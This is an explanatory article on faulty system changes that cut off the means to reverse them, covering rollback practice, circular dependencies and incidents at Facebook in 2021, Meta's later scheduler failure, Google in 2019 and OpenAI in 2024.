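# Faulty changes that disable the channels needed to reverse them

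## How changes are undone and what that depends on

Operators of large computer systems constantly install new software versions, edit settings, add machines and change the rules about who may connect to what. When a change is faulty, they usually roll it back, which means returning the system to its earlier state by reverting the change or restoring the previous version. A rollback needs a connection, a login and a stored copy of the old version, and these often come from the broken system itself. Even a small, well-understood fault can then cause an outage that lasts for hours, because nobody can deliver the correction.

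An engineer at home logs in remotely to a router in another city that connects her company's servers to the internet. To restrict the traffic it accepts, she writes a list of filter rules that permits web requests and applies it to the router's internet-facing side. Documentation from Cisco, a router maker, explains that every such list ends in an implicit rule that denies whatever the earlier rules have not permitted. She forgot to permit email and her own login session, so the company's email stops and her session freezes, leaving her no way to send the one command that would remove the list.

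Web requests still get through, so much of the router's data plane is working. The data plane is the part of a system that does the work users see, such as carrying traffic or answering requests. The engineer can no longer reach the control plane, which configures and directs the rest of the system. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, when the control plane of a server cluster fails, programs already running should normally carry on, and operators lose only the ability to make changes. That loss matters little until they need to undo a change.

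The engineer's recovery path is everything she would need to carry out the rollback, and it ran through the router she was trying to repair. Engineers reach equipment to inspect and repair it over a management network. Careful companies also build out-of-band access, a route intended to be independent of the network the equipment serves, such as a modem on a telephone line that plugs into the router's maintenance port. A working modem would have limited the engineer's delay to a few minutes, but without one somebody has to drive to the building.

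### Why operators roll back first

The engineer in the example knew at once what she had done. Often, though, errors climb some minutes after a release that contains many edits by different people, and nobody knows the cause. Rollback suits this situation because the operator only has to know which release to suspect, and can find out later what was wrong with it. Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that the Google team responsible for a suspect release "rolls back first and investigates the problem second", and that nobody treats a request to roll back as an attack on whoever wrote the code.

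Google's books on site reliability engineering, the company's name for the discipline of keeping large services running, contain the same rule. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of one of these books, Joyner, McCune and colleagues write that the typical first step in an incident is to safely roll back any suspect changes to the "last known good state". They add that a large fraction of the production problems that need human attention are self-inflicted, which is why engineers quickly suspect the latest change. In a talk to reliability engineers, Bejerano (2024) listed six generic mitigations, meaning measures that help against many faults whatever their cause, starting with rollback of programs and rollback of data.

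The main alternative to rolling back is to "roll forward" by writing and releasing a quick patch. Hilton argues against this because a developer with a manager at her desk, and more users hitting errors every minute, will make mistakes in coding, testing or deployment. Google has often seen hasty patches fail to fix the fault or make matters worse. Even a patch that works takes the system further from a properly tested state, whereas the old version has the great advantage of having recently handled real traffic.

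All this assumes that rollbacks are easy and carry little risk. Hilton states both assumptions, and recommends that a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks do so "just because", to find out what breaks. Database changes are a common problem. Suppose operators add a column to a database for a new version of a program, then discover a fault in that version. The old version has never run against the altered database, so going back to it is risky. Hilton's remedy is to first release a version identical to the old one except that it can handle the new layout. The team then alters the database, and only after that releases the version with the new features, so that every release has a predecessor the team can safely return to.

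Rolling back a security patch reopens the vulnerability it fixed, so Joyner and colleagues accept that operators must sometimes block such rollbacks. They reject a blanket ban because a patch can also contain bugs, and a ban would leave no way back to a stable version.

Operators usually pair rollback with a staged rollout, in which they release a change to a small part of a system first and extend it only if that part stays healthy. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends this for all changes, including those engineers feel fairly sure about. A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty change and makes it more likely that the machines and tools needed for the rollback are unaffected.

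### The five things a rollback needs

- A connection to the equipment. A change to routes, addresses or filter rules can cut it.
- Working tools, with which operators see what is wrong and send the correction. These stop if they run on the servers that the change broke.
- Permission. When the login system is down, it cannot confirm anyone's identity, and engineers with every right to enter stay outside.
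- A target able to receive the fix. A computer that crashes while starting up may never run long enough to fetch the correction.
- A copy of the old state. The command or fault that destroys the data can destroy the backups too.

A rollback needs all five at once, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. According to *Commit the Configuration*, a page in the router maker Juniper's manual, a device can store up to 49 earlier configurations. An engineer who has locked herself out of such a router may have 49 good earlier configurations and no way to load any of them. On the North American network operators' mailing list, DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, gave the usual method for undoing a mistake on these routers, which is to call up the previous configuration and activate it. Another engineer, Jay Hennigan, objected that this fails if you are working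 remotely and the mistake "breaks your ability to reach the box". DeLong replied that anyone in that position should have used a confirmed commit, a change that reverts automatically unless someone confirms it before a timer runs out.

People overlook permission most easily, because getting it normally takes a few seconds. Many organisations keep "break-glass" access for serious incidents, which bypasses the normal login or approval system. Joyner and colleagues point out that emergency credentials cannot come from the usual single sign-on service, because the outage may have taken that service down too. Short-lived credentials are good security practice, but they can expire before a long outage ends, so an organisation has to issue emergency credentials that outlast any outage it expects and accept the added risk of theft.

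An emergency route also depends on people knowing how to use it. *Emergency Response*, a Google chapter on handling incidents, describes command-line tools and alternative access methods that let the company's engineers roll back changes when other interfaces are unreachable. Google concedes that its engineers needed to know these tools better and test them more often.

Updates cause the most trouble when the target installs them itself. Joyner and colleagues give the example of a package manager (a program that installs other programs) that updates itself by overwriting its own file and restarting. If the new version cannot run, the package manager cannot reinstall the old version.

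Soft delete is a common way to protect the copy of the old state. It marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. This protects against a mistaken deletion only if the same mistake cannot also purge the marked data. Operators also need to know what the old state was. Joyner and colleagues call ignorance of a system's intended state a common source of problems. To address this, Google has each machine keep a list of its files with a checksum for each (a short code that changes if the file does), and a central service compares the list with what should be there.

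### Where the time goes

The time from the moment a faulty change does harm to the moment service returns has five parts:

T = detect + identify the change + reach the system + apply the reversal + restart

The table gives invented figures, in minutes, for the same faulty change at two companies. Engineers at the first can still log in remotely. At the second, the change has cut off remote access, so someone has to travel to the equipment, get into the building and find a way to log in there.

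| Part | Engineers can log in | Engineers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 | 5 |
| Identify the change | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the system | 1 | 300 |
| Apply the reversal | 1 | 1 |
| Restart | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 25 | 324 |

The reversal takes one minute in both companies. In the second, the outage lasts almost five and a half hours. Making the reversal instantaneous would shorten it by one minute, whereas halving the time to reach the system would save two and a half hours. A company that advertises one-click rollback is describing the "apply" term, which may be the least important of the five.

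In real outages, the parts of the sum can overlap, since a technician can set off before anyone has identified the change. The parts also affect one another. A fault that takes down the monitoring tools lengthens detection and identification as well as access. If each machine needs a visit, the "reach" and "apply" terms grow with the number of machines. Fifty technicians who need ten minutes per computer would take 20 hours to get through 6,000 computers, even if they knew the remedy from the start. The last three terms are the useful ones for comparing outages, because together they measure how long the reversal took once operators knew the fault.

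### DNS and BGP

Two internet systems are repeatedly involved in outages of this kind. One is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses computers use to contact one another. To reach a server by name, a program first requests the address from a DNS server, and it usually stores the answer for a while. If DNS fails, a working server can be unreachable for every program that has only its name.

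Repair tools are among the programs that depend on DNS. Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook, reported that DNS is so dependable that engineers often forget it is a remote system and treat it like a file on their own machine. Meta has been changing many of its tools to accept numeric addresses in an emergency, though it admits that modern 128-bit addresses are hard to remember or write down.

The separate networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each can deliver traffic to. Each network announces its blocks of addresses to its neighbours, the neighbours pass the announcements on, and routers use them to choose paths. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet soon has no route to it, even if every machine inside is still running.

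### How circular dependencies build up

*The Night Watch* (Mickens, 2013), a comic essay by a Microsoft researcher about the miseries of debugging low-level software, gives an early description of this problem. Mickens is working on a file system that runs over a network, and his machines keep crashing. When a colleague asks whether he has checked the log files, he replies that he would if he had not broken every component that a logging system needs, and then shouts, "I HAVE NO TOOLS BECAUSE I'VE DESTROYED MY TOOLS WITH MY TOOLS".

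Mickens had a circular dependency, a loop in which a system cannot start, or engineers cannot repair it, without something that needs that system. Technology companies are prone to these loops because they run their own tools on their own products. This practice is sensible because it saves them from building everything twice and lets them find faults before customers do. GitHub, which hosts source code, keeps its own code on github.com, so in the simplest case it needed GitHub to repair GitHub. It handles this by keeping a separate mirror of the code, as well as ready-built copies of its software for rolling back.

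Everybody at GitHub could see that loop, but others are harder to spot. The company gives the hypothetical example of a database failure that stops github.com from serving downloads. Engineers have a script to repair the database. The script might try to download a tool from GitHub, which anyone reading it carefully would notice. It might instead run a tool already on the machine's disk that checks GitHub for updates each time it starts and hangs if it gets no response. Or it might call another internal service that fetches a file from GitHub. GitHub used to rely on each team to find these dependencies by reviewing its own scripts, and it admits that many were found only during an incident.

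According to Meta, careful engineers keep adding circular dependencies because infrastructure is ordinary software that has to run somewhere, receive upgrades, store data and read settings. A team that builds the lowest layers could write all of this support itself, but that is impractical at Meta's scale, so it uses shared systems, some of which depend on the layer it is building. Many of these dependencies are introduced by changes that look harmless. Meta found that a routine Python upgrade had made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Authorization checks, presumably added for good security reasons, made emergency utilities depend on the company's web front end.

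These circular dependencies do no harm while everything is running, because each system can already reach the other. Meta (2026) judges the risk from them low in regular operation but far higher when it has to start a whole region of data centres from nothing. Cached responses also hide these dependencies, since they let a program run for some time without the service it depends on. Monitoring live traffic is not enough to identify them either, since Meta found that the services its systems need in order to recover differ from the ones they communicate with day to day.

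Meta finds dependency loops with BellJar, a test environment that gives a service empty machines and simulates an outage of every other system except those on an approved list. If the service cannot start, the list is incomplete. Many teams discovered dependencies they had not known about when they first tried it. But each team lists only what its own service needs directly, so a loop that passes through several teams becomes visible only when someone combines their lists.

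## Facebook's 2021 outage and Meta's later scheduler failure

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Their owner, which changed its name from Facebook to Meta later that month, had run a single maintenance command that disconnected its data centres and cut off the engineers who needed to reverse it. In June 2026 Meta described another incident, in which a faulty update stopped the program that would normally have removed it. That time the engineers had a tested tool that worked without the broken program, and most users noticed only a short interruption.

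### One command takes down the backbone

When someone opens one of Facebook's apps, the request goes first to a small facility nearby that connects the company to the rest of the internet. It then crosses Facebook's backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable, to a large data centre that holds the user's data. The response returns by the same route.

Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router's software. In an account published the next day, Facebook traced the outage to one of these routine jobs. A command meant to assess the global backbone's available capacity took down every connection in it. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, attributed the outage to configuration changes that maintenance commands made on the backbone routers. Draining a router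 means moving traffic off it so that engineers can work on it, which is harmless as long as other routers can take the traffic.

Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug kept it from blocking this one. An outside expert quoted in Communications of the ACM called the company negligent, arguing that because all tools have bugs, actions with such serious consequences need further safeguards. The criticism seems fair, since Facebook described no safeguard besides the audit tool and no procedure for trying the command on one part of the backbone before the rest.

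A second failure followed within minutes. Facebook's smaller facilities also house its DNS servers and announce the servers' addresses to the internet through BGP. As a safeguard, a DNS server that cannot reach the data centres withdraws its announcement, because its site probably has a bad connection and users will do better with another site. On 4 October no site could reach a data centre, so every site withdrew its announcements. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet had no route to them and could no longer look up facebook.com.

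Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS service. Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC, and lookups of facebook.com began to fail about ten minutes later. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected their own service. By 15:58 they had found that the routes to Facebook's DNS servers were gone, although routes to some other Facebook addresses remained.

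ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis* found that the apps were already returning errors before DNS failed and continued to do so for some time after it came back. These measurements agree with Facebook's statement that the backbone failed first, and they do not support the many early reports that blamed DNS for the whole outage. Working DNS servers would not have kept the apps running, though they might have kept some of the tools that engineers needed for the repair working.

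### Why engineers had to go to the buildings

Facebook's engineers normally reach the data centres over the networks that had just failed. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they use to investigate and fix outages. APNIC (2021), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reproduced Facebook's first statement, in which the company said that this had complicated both diagnosis and repair.

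The outage also disrupted ordinary office work. *Locked out and totally down* (Heath, 2021) reports that staff could email one another but not anyone outside the company, and some turned to FaceTime and Discord. Many also couldn't use Google Docs and Zoom, which Facebook does not run, because employees sign in to them with their Facebook work accounts. Those who had signed in to Google Docs before the outage kept their access, since only the sign-in had failed.

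Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a second-hand description of the resulting deadlock from someone who had spoken to a person working on the recovery. The source said that most employees were working from home and could not revert the change remotely, while those inside the buildings could not use the internal tools, which depended on Facebook's unreachable domains. The source blamed a routine BGP update, whereas Facebook later said that losing the backbone caused the BGP withdrawals. The source's description of the deadlock does fit Facebook's own account.

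A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Facebook Is Down* (2021) passed on a report of another circular dependency. The registrar for facebook.com, the company that records which DNS servers answer for the name, was RegistrarSafe, probably a unit of Facebook. RegistrarSafe's website relied on Facebook's DNS servers, so it would also have been offline for anyone trying to move facebook.com to outside DNS servers. The move would have helped only a little, since the data centres would still have been unreachable.

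Out-of-band access is meant for this situation, but Facebook reported that "our primary and out-of-band network access was down" and did not explain why. The emergency network may have shared cables or routers with the backbone. It may instead have had its own lines but needed DNS to find the equipment, or needed a login service in one of the disconnected data centres. Each problem has a different remedy: separate lines, numeric addresses, or credentials that the equipment can check locally. Meta later found that its emergency tools depended on DNS and on the web front end, which makes the last two explanations plausible, but it did not connect either dependency to the outage.

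Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres to find the fault and restart the systems. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook designs the hardware and routers inside to be hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures that let them enter and work on the machines. They could not confirm the cause or restore the backbone until they had done so.

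Facebook defended the design, arguing that much better security every day is worth "a slower recovery from a hopefully rare event". Outsiders cannot check this judgement because Facebook did not say how much of the delay came from the security measures and how much from travel or diagnosis.

Martinho and Strickx saw BGP activity from Facebook resume at about 21:00 UTC, about five hours and twenty minutes after the trouble began. Facebook has not said how much of that time it spent finding the fault, getting to the equipment and making the repair. The first two overlapped because the engineers could confirm the cause only on site. Once they understood the backbone fault, reversing it therefore took at most five hours and twenty minutes.

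### Badges and the angle grinder

Some of the most repeated details of the outage are missing from Facebook's account and come mainly from employees who talked to reporters that day. San Jose Inside's *Gone in Minutes, Out for Hours* reprints a New York Times report by Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, who cited an internal memo about a small team that Facebook had sent to its data centre in Santa Clara, California, to attempt a "manual reset" of the servers. Three people with knowledge of the matter told them that service returned after a team got in. Heath's two sources also described a repair at one data centre in California. Facebook wrote of sending engineers to "the data centers", in the plural, and named none, so other teams may have been working elsewhere.

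The story about badges began with a tweet by Frenkel, who wrote that a Facebook worker had told her employees could not get into buildings to assess the outage because their badges did not open the doors. That afternoon, de Bruyn (2021) copied the tweet's text to the North American network operators' mailing list in *massive facebook outage presently*. The Times article reported that some employees who had returned to the office could not enter buildings and conference rooms, and that security engineers said they could not get to server areas.

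The claim became broader as it spread. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard that no employee's keycard worked, because the cards had to contact an unreachable server. One of his readers, who had installed many such systems, objected that door controllers are supposed to use permissions stored in their own memory when the network fails, and that this had been standard for 30 years. Some badges probably did fail, since several employees described the problem to reporters. It is much less certain that this delayed the repair. Krebs on Security offered it only as a possible reason, and Facebook attributed the delay to the way it secures its data centres, without mentioning badges.

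The Verge retracted a report that engineers had used an angle grinder to cut their way into a cage of servers. It added the claim to Heath's article as a "confirmed report" at 9:06 p.m. Eastern time and removed it 19 minutes later, explaining that the reporter had withdrawn the confirmation. HotHardware's *Was Facebook's Outage Really An Accident, A Hack Or Sabotage?* traced the story to the New York Times, which had also corrected it.

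A correction from the reporter, Isaac, reached the network operators' list the next day. In *Disaster Recovery Process*, deleskie (2021) had remarked that when an outage costs so much per hour, "doors open with a fire axe". Niels Bakker, another list member, asked him to stop spreading fake news and quoted the correction. According to Isaac, physical security had made it hard for the team to enter, but nobody had needed a saw or a grinder.

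People kept repeating the story anyway. On 5 October another reader of Schneier's blog told a version with a door instead of a cage and attributed it to Facebook employees in their social circle. Such anonymous second-hand accounts are too weak to outweigh a retraction by the reporter who published the claim. Facebook did confirm that physical security slowed the engineers down.

### Bringing the data centres back

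Restoring the backbone reconnected the data centres, but Facebook did not want to switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and ten megawatts is roughly what 8,000 American homes use. Facebook feared that a sudden reversal would endanger "everything from electrical systems to caches". Caches store recent answers so that the main databases don't have to repeat the same work. If the caches are empty or overloaded, a rush of traffic can overwhelm the databases.

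A rush was likely because apps that get no answer try again, sometimes aggressively, and so do their users. Martinho and Strickx estimated that DNS services around the world were handling 30 times their usual number of queries during the outage. Heath reported that Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked employees who were not working on the recovery to be patient and not to "rush to reload everything".

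Facebook brought the load back gradually and reported no further system-wide failures. For years it had run "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes offline a service, a data centre or a whole region (a group of data centre buildings that share power and network connections). Facebook credited these drills with giving its engineers the experience to manage the rising load. However, it had never run a drill that simulated the loss of its global backbone, which left engineers unable to reach any of its data centres.

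According to ThousandEyes' measurements, the apps were unavailable until about 22:45 UTC, an hour and three quarters after BGP activity resumed. The restart took about a quarter of the seven hours that users were without service, and faster access to the buildings would not have removed that part of the delay.

### A scheduler that stopped its own database

Meta runs most of its software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. A control plane called Twine manages them across millions of machines. Its schedulers assign each container to a machine and start, stop and move containers as needed. They need a small, very dependable database, which Meta calls a metadata store, to record the current state and determine which copy of a scheduler is in charge.

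For many years that database was ZooKeeper, an open-source program, and the company kept it off Twine to avoid a circular dependency. Facebook's *Containerizing ZooKeeper with Twine* explains that the company gave this up because it had to build separate tools for ZooKeeper's releases, settings, security and restarts, and these were worse than the standard ones. The release tool, for example, lacked the robust health checks and revert functions that other teams had. Each ZooKeeper database normally has five copies and can lose data if three fail together, yet engineers often found that the separate tools had put several copies in one data centre. Replacing a failed machine by hand typically took 12 hours, but when the first machine failed under Twine, Twine found a replacement in under 90 seconds.

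Facebook moved all its ZooKeeper databases onto Twine, including those that Twine itself needed. It knew this created circular dependencies and built an emergency route around each one. A scheduler normally controls a small program on every machine, but engineers can take control of that program and start a container themselves. They need only a short text file describing the container, and the file is easy to back up. Other emergency tools use numeric addresses instead of the service directory, and fetch programs directly from the store that holds the originals.

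The later incident involved Zelos, a metadata store with the same role. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta had tried to keep the levels of the system separate. A cluster scheduler ran ordinary jobs. Twine also ran the cluster scheduler in containers, but used a separate set of higher-level schedulers so that the cluster scheduler would not manage itself.

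The cluster scheduler was managing a Zelos database that the higher-level schedulers should have managed. The engineers call this a dependency inversion, because a low-level system that others need in order to run had come to rely on one of those others. Nobody noticed the inversion while both systems were working.

Meta later released a version of its cluster scheduler with a bug that made it stop jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs was the Zelos database, which the scheduler needed, so the scheduler stopped too. Engineers had the old version, had permission to install it, and could reach the machines, but they would normally have reverted the release through the scheduler, which was no longer running.

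They repaired the system in this order:

1. They drained user traffic from the affected data centre and sent it to others.
2. They worked out which machines had been running the scheduler and put the right version of the program on one.
3. With the BellJar tools, they started the scheduler in a "recovery container", which does not need a working scheduler to launch it. They used settings that switched off the faulty part of the code.
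4. The scheduler took control of the cluster again and began restarting the jobs it had stopped.
5. They reverted the original release in the usual way.
6. They shut down the recovery container, so that Twine was again managing the cluster normally, and brought the users back.

Moving the traffic restored service for users, and disabling the faulty code restored the scheduler. Rollback was the fifth step in the recovery, and the engineers could do it only after they had repaired the rollback tool. Afterwards they moved the Zelos database under a top-level scheduler, which removed the inversion.

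### Testing recovery with everything else switched off

The recovery container came from the same project as BellJar, Meta's test environment for simulated outages. The ZooKeeper team had built an early framework of this kind because it expected engineers to add new loops by accident and untested instructions to go out of date.

For each test, a team writes down the steps an engineer would take to recover the service and a way to check whether the result is healthy. Teams start with every other system on the approved list, then cut the list to the minimum. BellJar blocks all traffic the list doesn't allow, even messages that a program sends to helpers on its own machine.

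The test returns either true or false. Meta defines "true" to mean that the written steps will recover the service in any outage where the systems on the list still work. Teams can run the test on each new release before it goes live. The steps include the commands a person would type in an emergency, and each successful test generates new instructions from them, which keeps the documentation up to date.

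During the project, Meta also found that many teams were building the same emergency tools separately. It replaced these with shared ones, including a way to start containers without a scheduler, a way to deliver programs when the usual system is down, and a central collection of the container descriptions needed for both. It also gave the tools their own access controls. In the scheduler incident, engineers needed to start a container and get the right program onto a machine, and Meta had built these tools to do both.

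None of this prevented the inversion. Lopreiato and colleagues do not explain how it got past Meta's checks. A likely reason is that testing whether Zelos can start on an empty machine does not reveal which scheduler manages it in the live system. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes further tests for start-up dependencies among Twine's own services, which Meta says find "most, if not all" of the risks. Meta also keeps a recovery kit for restarting the parts of Twine that Twine itself needs, in case the tests miss a loop. Meta announces in the same article that it has put the problem of circular dependencies to rest, but its evidence does not support that, since the tests may still miss some.

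Few engineers had used the recovery tools because major outages are so rare, and Lopreiato and colleagues worried that people would use them badly under stress. Meta now requires teams to practise recovery scenarios with the tools regularly.

Meta has also made its storm drills harsher, and now cuts power to whole production regions without taking protective steps first. It worked up to this by testing in new regions before they went live, then in copies of production regions and in its smallest live ones. While preparing for the loss of a region, engineers found another fault that disabled the systems needed to repair it. When a region loses power, Twine sends its services a signal to shut down. The signal also shut down the parts of Twine that were sending it, so some services never received it and kept running with nothing to manage them. Meta fixed this by letting Twine's control plane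 ignore power-related shutdown signals.

These exercises mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta was still preparing to run them on regions serving live user traffic. They also simulated the loss of one region while the others and the network between them kept working, which is a severe test but a different kind of failure from the one in 2021.

### Why the second failure stayed small

In both the 2021 outage and the scheduler failure, a change stopped the system that engineers would have used to reverse it. The scheduler failure was easier to handle because Meta had released the new scheduler in stages, and only one data centre was affected when the bug appeared. The others could take over its users, so millions of people did not have to wait while engineers repaired the scheduler. The 2021 command acted on the whole backbone at once, so Facebook had nowhere to redirect its users.

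The engineers in the second case could also still use the network to find the right machines, log in and copy a program to them. Their success is good evidence for keeping a tested tool outside the loop, but it does not show that the same tool would have helped in 2021, when nobody could reach the machines to run it. Lopreiato and colleagues do not say when the incident happened or how long the repair took, so it is unclear how much faster it was than the 2021 repair.

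They do say it would have been substantially worse without the recovery tool. Meta's wider experience suggests that loops of this kind prolong incidents. Its *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale* reports that incidents caused by dependencies take twice as long to bring under control as others. Meta blames a policy that let teams depend on any system they liked while its infrastructure grew fourfold in five years.

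Lopreiato and colleagues describe staged rollout as Meta's practice for all changes. The practice did not stop a fault from spreading in December 2024. According to Mitra (2026), in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, a configuration change that month caused routing errors in every region, and within minutes the programs that handle BGP were crashing in several of them. This time engineers did roll back the change, but the routing was already inconsistent and the rollback could not restore a clean state. Routers work out their paths from messages they exchange with one another, so restoring the old settings does not necessarily clear bad information that has already spread.

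Meta stopped training its machine-learning models, blocked new releases and switched off its automatic repair systems to prevent more damage. To recover fully, staff had to cut and restore power to equipment in the data centres, and several more days of work followed. Mitra believes an AI agent monitoring the routers could have reduced all this to a 15-minute investigation and a targeted rollback. But the crashes began within minutes of the change, so a rollback after 15 minutes might also have come too late.

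## Google in 2019 and OpenAI in 2024: repair tools blocked by overload

In 2021 Facebook's engineers completely lost their connection to the data centres. An intact connection can be almost as useless if it is so full of other traffic that engineers' commands arrive late or not at all. Google had this problem in June 2019, after a maintenance program removed much of its network capacity in parts of North and South America. OpenAI had it in December 2024, when a new monitoring program flooded the servers that accept engineers' commands. Each company took more than three hours to restore full service after finding the cause.

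### How a maintenance program stopped Google's network control plane

Google divides the machines at each data-centre site into clusters, each with its own management software that starts and stops programs, or "jobs". The control plane of Google's network runs as a set of jobs. Google had spread those jobs over several clusters at each site, so that the failure of one cluster's management software would not reduce the network's capacity.

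When a site needs new power equipment or more network capacity, automation software signals the cluster managers to clear the machines. Each job's label determines whether the manager moves it elsewhere or stops it until the work is over. Google Cloud's incident report (2019) identified two wrong settings and a bug that together defeated the precautions. The network control jobs were labeled to be stopped, and their clusters were wrongly eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug allowed the automation to stop several independent clusters at once, even at different sites.

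Maintenance of this rare type began at one site at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time on Sunday 2 June. The automation made a list of jobs to stop there. The list included clusters that also ran network control jobs for other sites, and the automation stopped everything on it.

Google designs its network to "fail static", meaning it keeps carrying traffic for a time after losing its control plane. The network ran this way for only a few minutes before the BGP routes between some of the sites disappeared, and users began to notice between 11:47 and 11:49.

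Google vice president Treynor Sloss wrote the next day, in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (2019), that the affected regions had stopped using more than half of their network capacity. The remaining capacity could not carry all the traffic, so the network dropped large transfers that could wait to save small, urgent ones. YouTube's views fell by only 2.5% for an hour, and about 1% of active Gmail users had problems. But customers who rented machines in the worst-hit regions could not reach them at all until the network recovered.

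### Repair tools on a congested network

Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools shared the network with everyone else's traffic and had to compete for the remaining capacity. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had similar trouble in 2021 when its internal network became congested.

Even partial losses can disable a tool that relies on many exchanges over the network. Google measured losses of up to 33% of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, between customers' machines in one eastern region. If a third of packets are lost in each direction, a request and its reply both get through only four times in nine. Without resending, a task that needs ten such exchanges in a row would succeed about once in 3,300 attempts. Software normally resends lost packets, so the tool may eventually finish, but it waits before each new attempt. Google did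 not publish the losses for its own tools.

Google had backup plans for the failure of these tools. Engineers travelled to secure facilities built to withstand the worst disasters and lowered the priority of less important traffic to relieve the congestion. Google Cloud acknowledged that these measures also slowed the diagnosis. The engineers identified the root cause at 1:01 p.m., 76 minutes after the maintenance began.

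Treynor Sloss gave a more flattering account, in which engineers detected the problem within seconds and "quickly identified the cause of the network congestion". Both accounts may be accurate, since the engineers could have seen at once that capacity was missing but needed an hour to find that a maintenance program had removed it. According to both accounts, congestion slowed both the diagnosis and the repair.

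### Google had to rebuild the old configuration

The engineers halted the maintenance automation as soon as they understood what it had done. It had stopped every copy of the control plane at several locations, and the configuration data was lost, so restarting the control jobs was not enough to reverse the change. Google had to rebuild the data and distribute it over the damaged network.

Google did not say where the configuration data had been kept. Its fix was to make the control plane at each site store its configuration permanently, which implies that the running jobs had held the only usable copies. If so, the data could survive the loss of any one job, but not the loss of all of them at once.

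The new configuration began to roll out at 2:03 p.m., about an hour after the engineers had halted the automation. Network capacity started to return at 3:19, and full service resumed at 4:10. More than two thirds of the outage came after Google knew the cause and had stopped it from doing further harm. Google expected permanently stored configurations to shorten recovery "by an order of magnitude", which would cut the three-hour recovery to about 20 minutes.

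A safety feature further delayed the recovery of Cloud VPN, which gives customers encrypted connections to their machines at Google. During the outage, Cloud VPN's own control plane entered a protective state designed to shield existing connections from potentially incorrect changes. Engineers had to intervene to take it out of that state in three regions, where VPN connections did not recover until 4:30.

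### How a monitoring program overwhelmed OpenAI's clusters

OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its other products on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, an open-source program that does much the same job as Meta's Twine. Engineers and programs communicate with a cluster's control plane through its API servers to check what is running and to start or remove anything.

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a telemetry service to collect measurements of how its control planes were behaving, as part of an effort to make its systems more reliable. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service's configuration made every machine in a cluster perform resource-intensive operations on the API servers, and each operation used more resources in larger clusters.

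Load of this kind rises steeply with cluster size. If the load from one operation is proportional to the number of machines, n, and all n machines perform it, the total is proportional to n². A cluster of 4,000 machines would then put 1,600 times as much load on its API servers as a test cluster of 100. These cluster sizes are hypothetical, since OpenAI disclosed only that thousands of machines were sending requests at once, but they illustrate how a test on a small cluster could miss the fault.

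OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found nothing wrong. Engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory it would use in every cluster, because they worried it might leave too little for other programs. They did not check its effect on the API servers. Surfing Complexity points out that software can pass every functional test and still fail this way, and that even a trial with real traffic cannot reveal a fault that appears only under full load.

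An engineer who runs Kubernetes at another company wrote on the blog ahmet.im that monitoring programs there also query the API servers from every machine. The engineer described a similar incident that had occurred only in the largest clusters.

### Why the damage stayed hidden during the rollout

OpenAI's data plane could not run for long without the control plane, because its programs found one another through DNS, which depended on the API servers.

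The programs kept working until the DNS answers stored on each machine expired, which happened over about 20 minutes. OpenAI monitored the programs' health during the rollout but did not monitor the clusters' health closely enough, so the rollout continued.

The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI began applying the change to its clusters at 2:51 p.m. Pacific time, and the first alerts came 22 minutes later. The change reached the last cluster at 3:20, and the effect on customers peaked at 3:40, when the last stored answers would have been expiring. The expiry also made the overload worse, because machines without stored answers sent more queries to the DNS servers, which put more load on the API servers.

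According to ahmet.im, the telemetry service was only the trigger, and the underlying fault was that DNS could not work without the control plane. CoreDNS, a DNS program often used with Kubernetes, would keep serving its old records after losing contact with the API servers, and OpenAI presumably used something else, according to the blog.

The same post calls the speed of the rollout both impressive and concerning. The engineer's own company updates one region at a time and waits 30 to 60 minutes between batches, while OpenAI reached all its clusters in 29 minutes. The stored DNS answers would have expired during a 30-minute wait, so the fault should have become visible after the first batch if that batch included a large cluster.

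### Removing the program through the servers it had overloaded

OpenAI's engineers identified the cause at 3:16, three minutes after the first alerts and just as customers began to notice errors. They had tools for rolling back bad releases, but to remove the telemetry service they had to send a command to the API servers, which were too busy with its requests to accept the command.

The network was intact, the engineers had permission, and they knew exactly what to delete. They needed the load on the API servers to fall below what the servers could handle, at least long enough for one command to get through. They tried three approaches at once:

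- They made the clusters smaller, which left fewer machines sending requests. If the load really grew with the square of the cluster's size, halving a cluster would have cut it by three quarters.
- They blocked network access to the API servers' administrative functions. This kept new expensive requests out and gave the servers time to recover.
- They gave the API servers more computing resources, so that they could work through the pending requests and accept the command to remove the service.

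Each approach carried a risk. Shrinking a cluster removes machines that serve users. Blocking network access can shut out engineers along with the unwanted requests, unless the engineers have an exempt route. Surfing Complexity calls such improvised repairs gambles and says it is easy to imagine one making matters worse.

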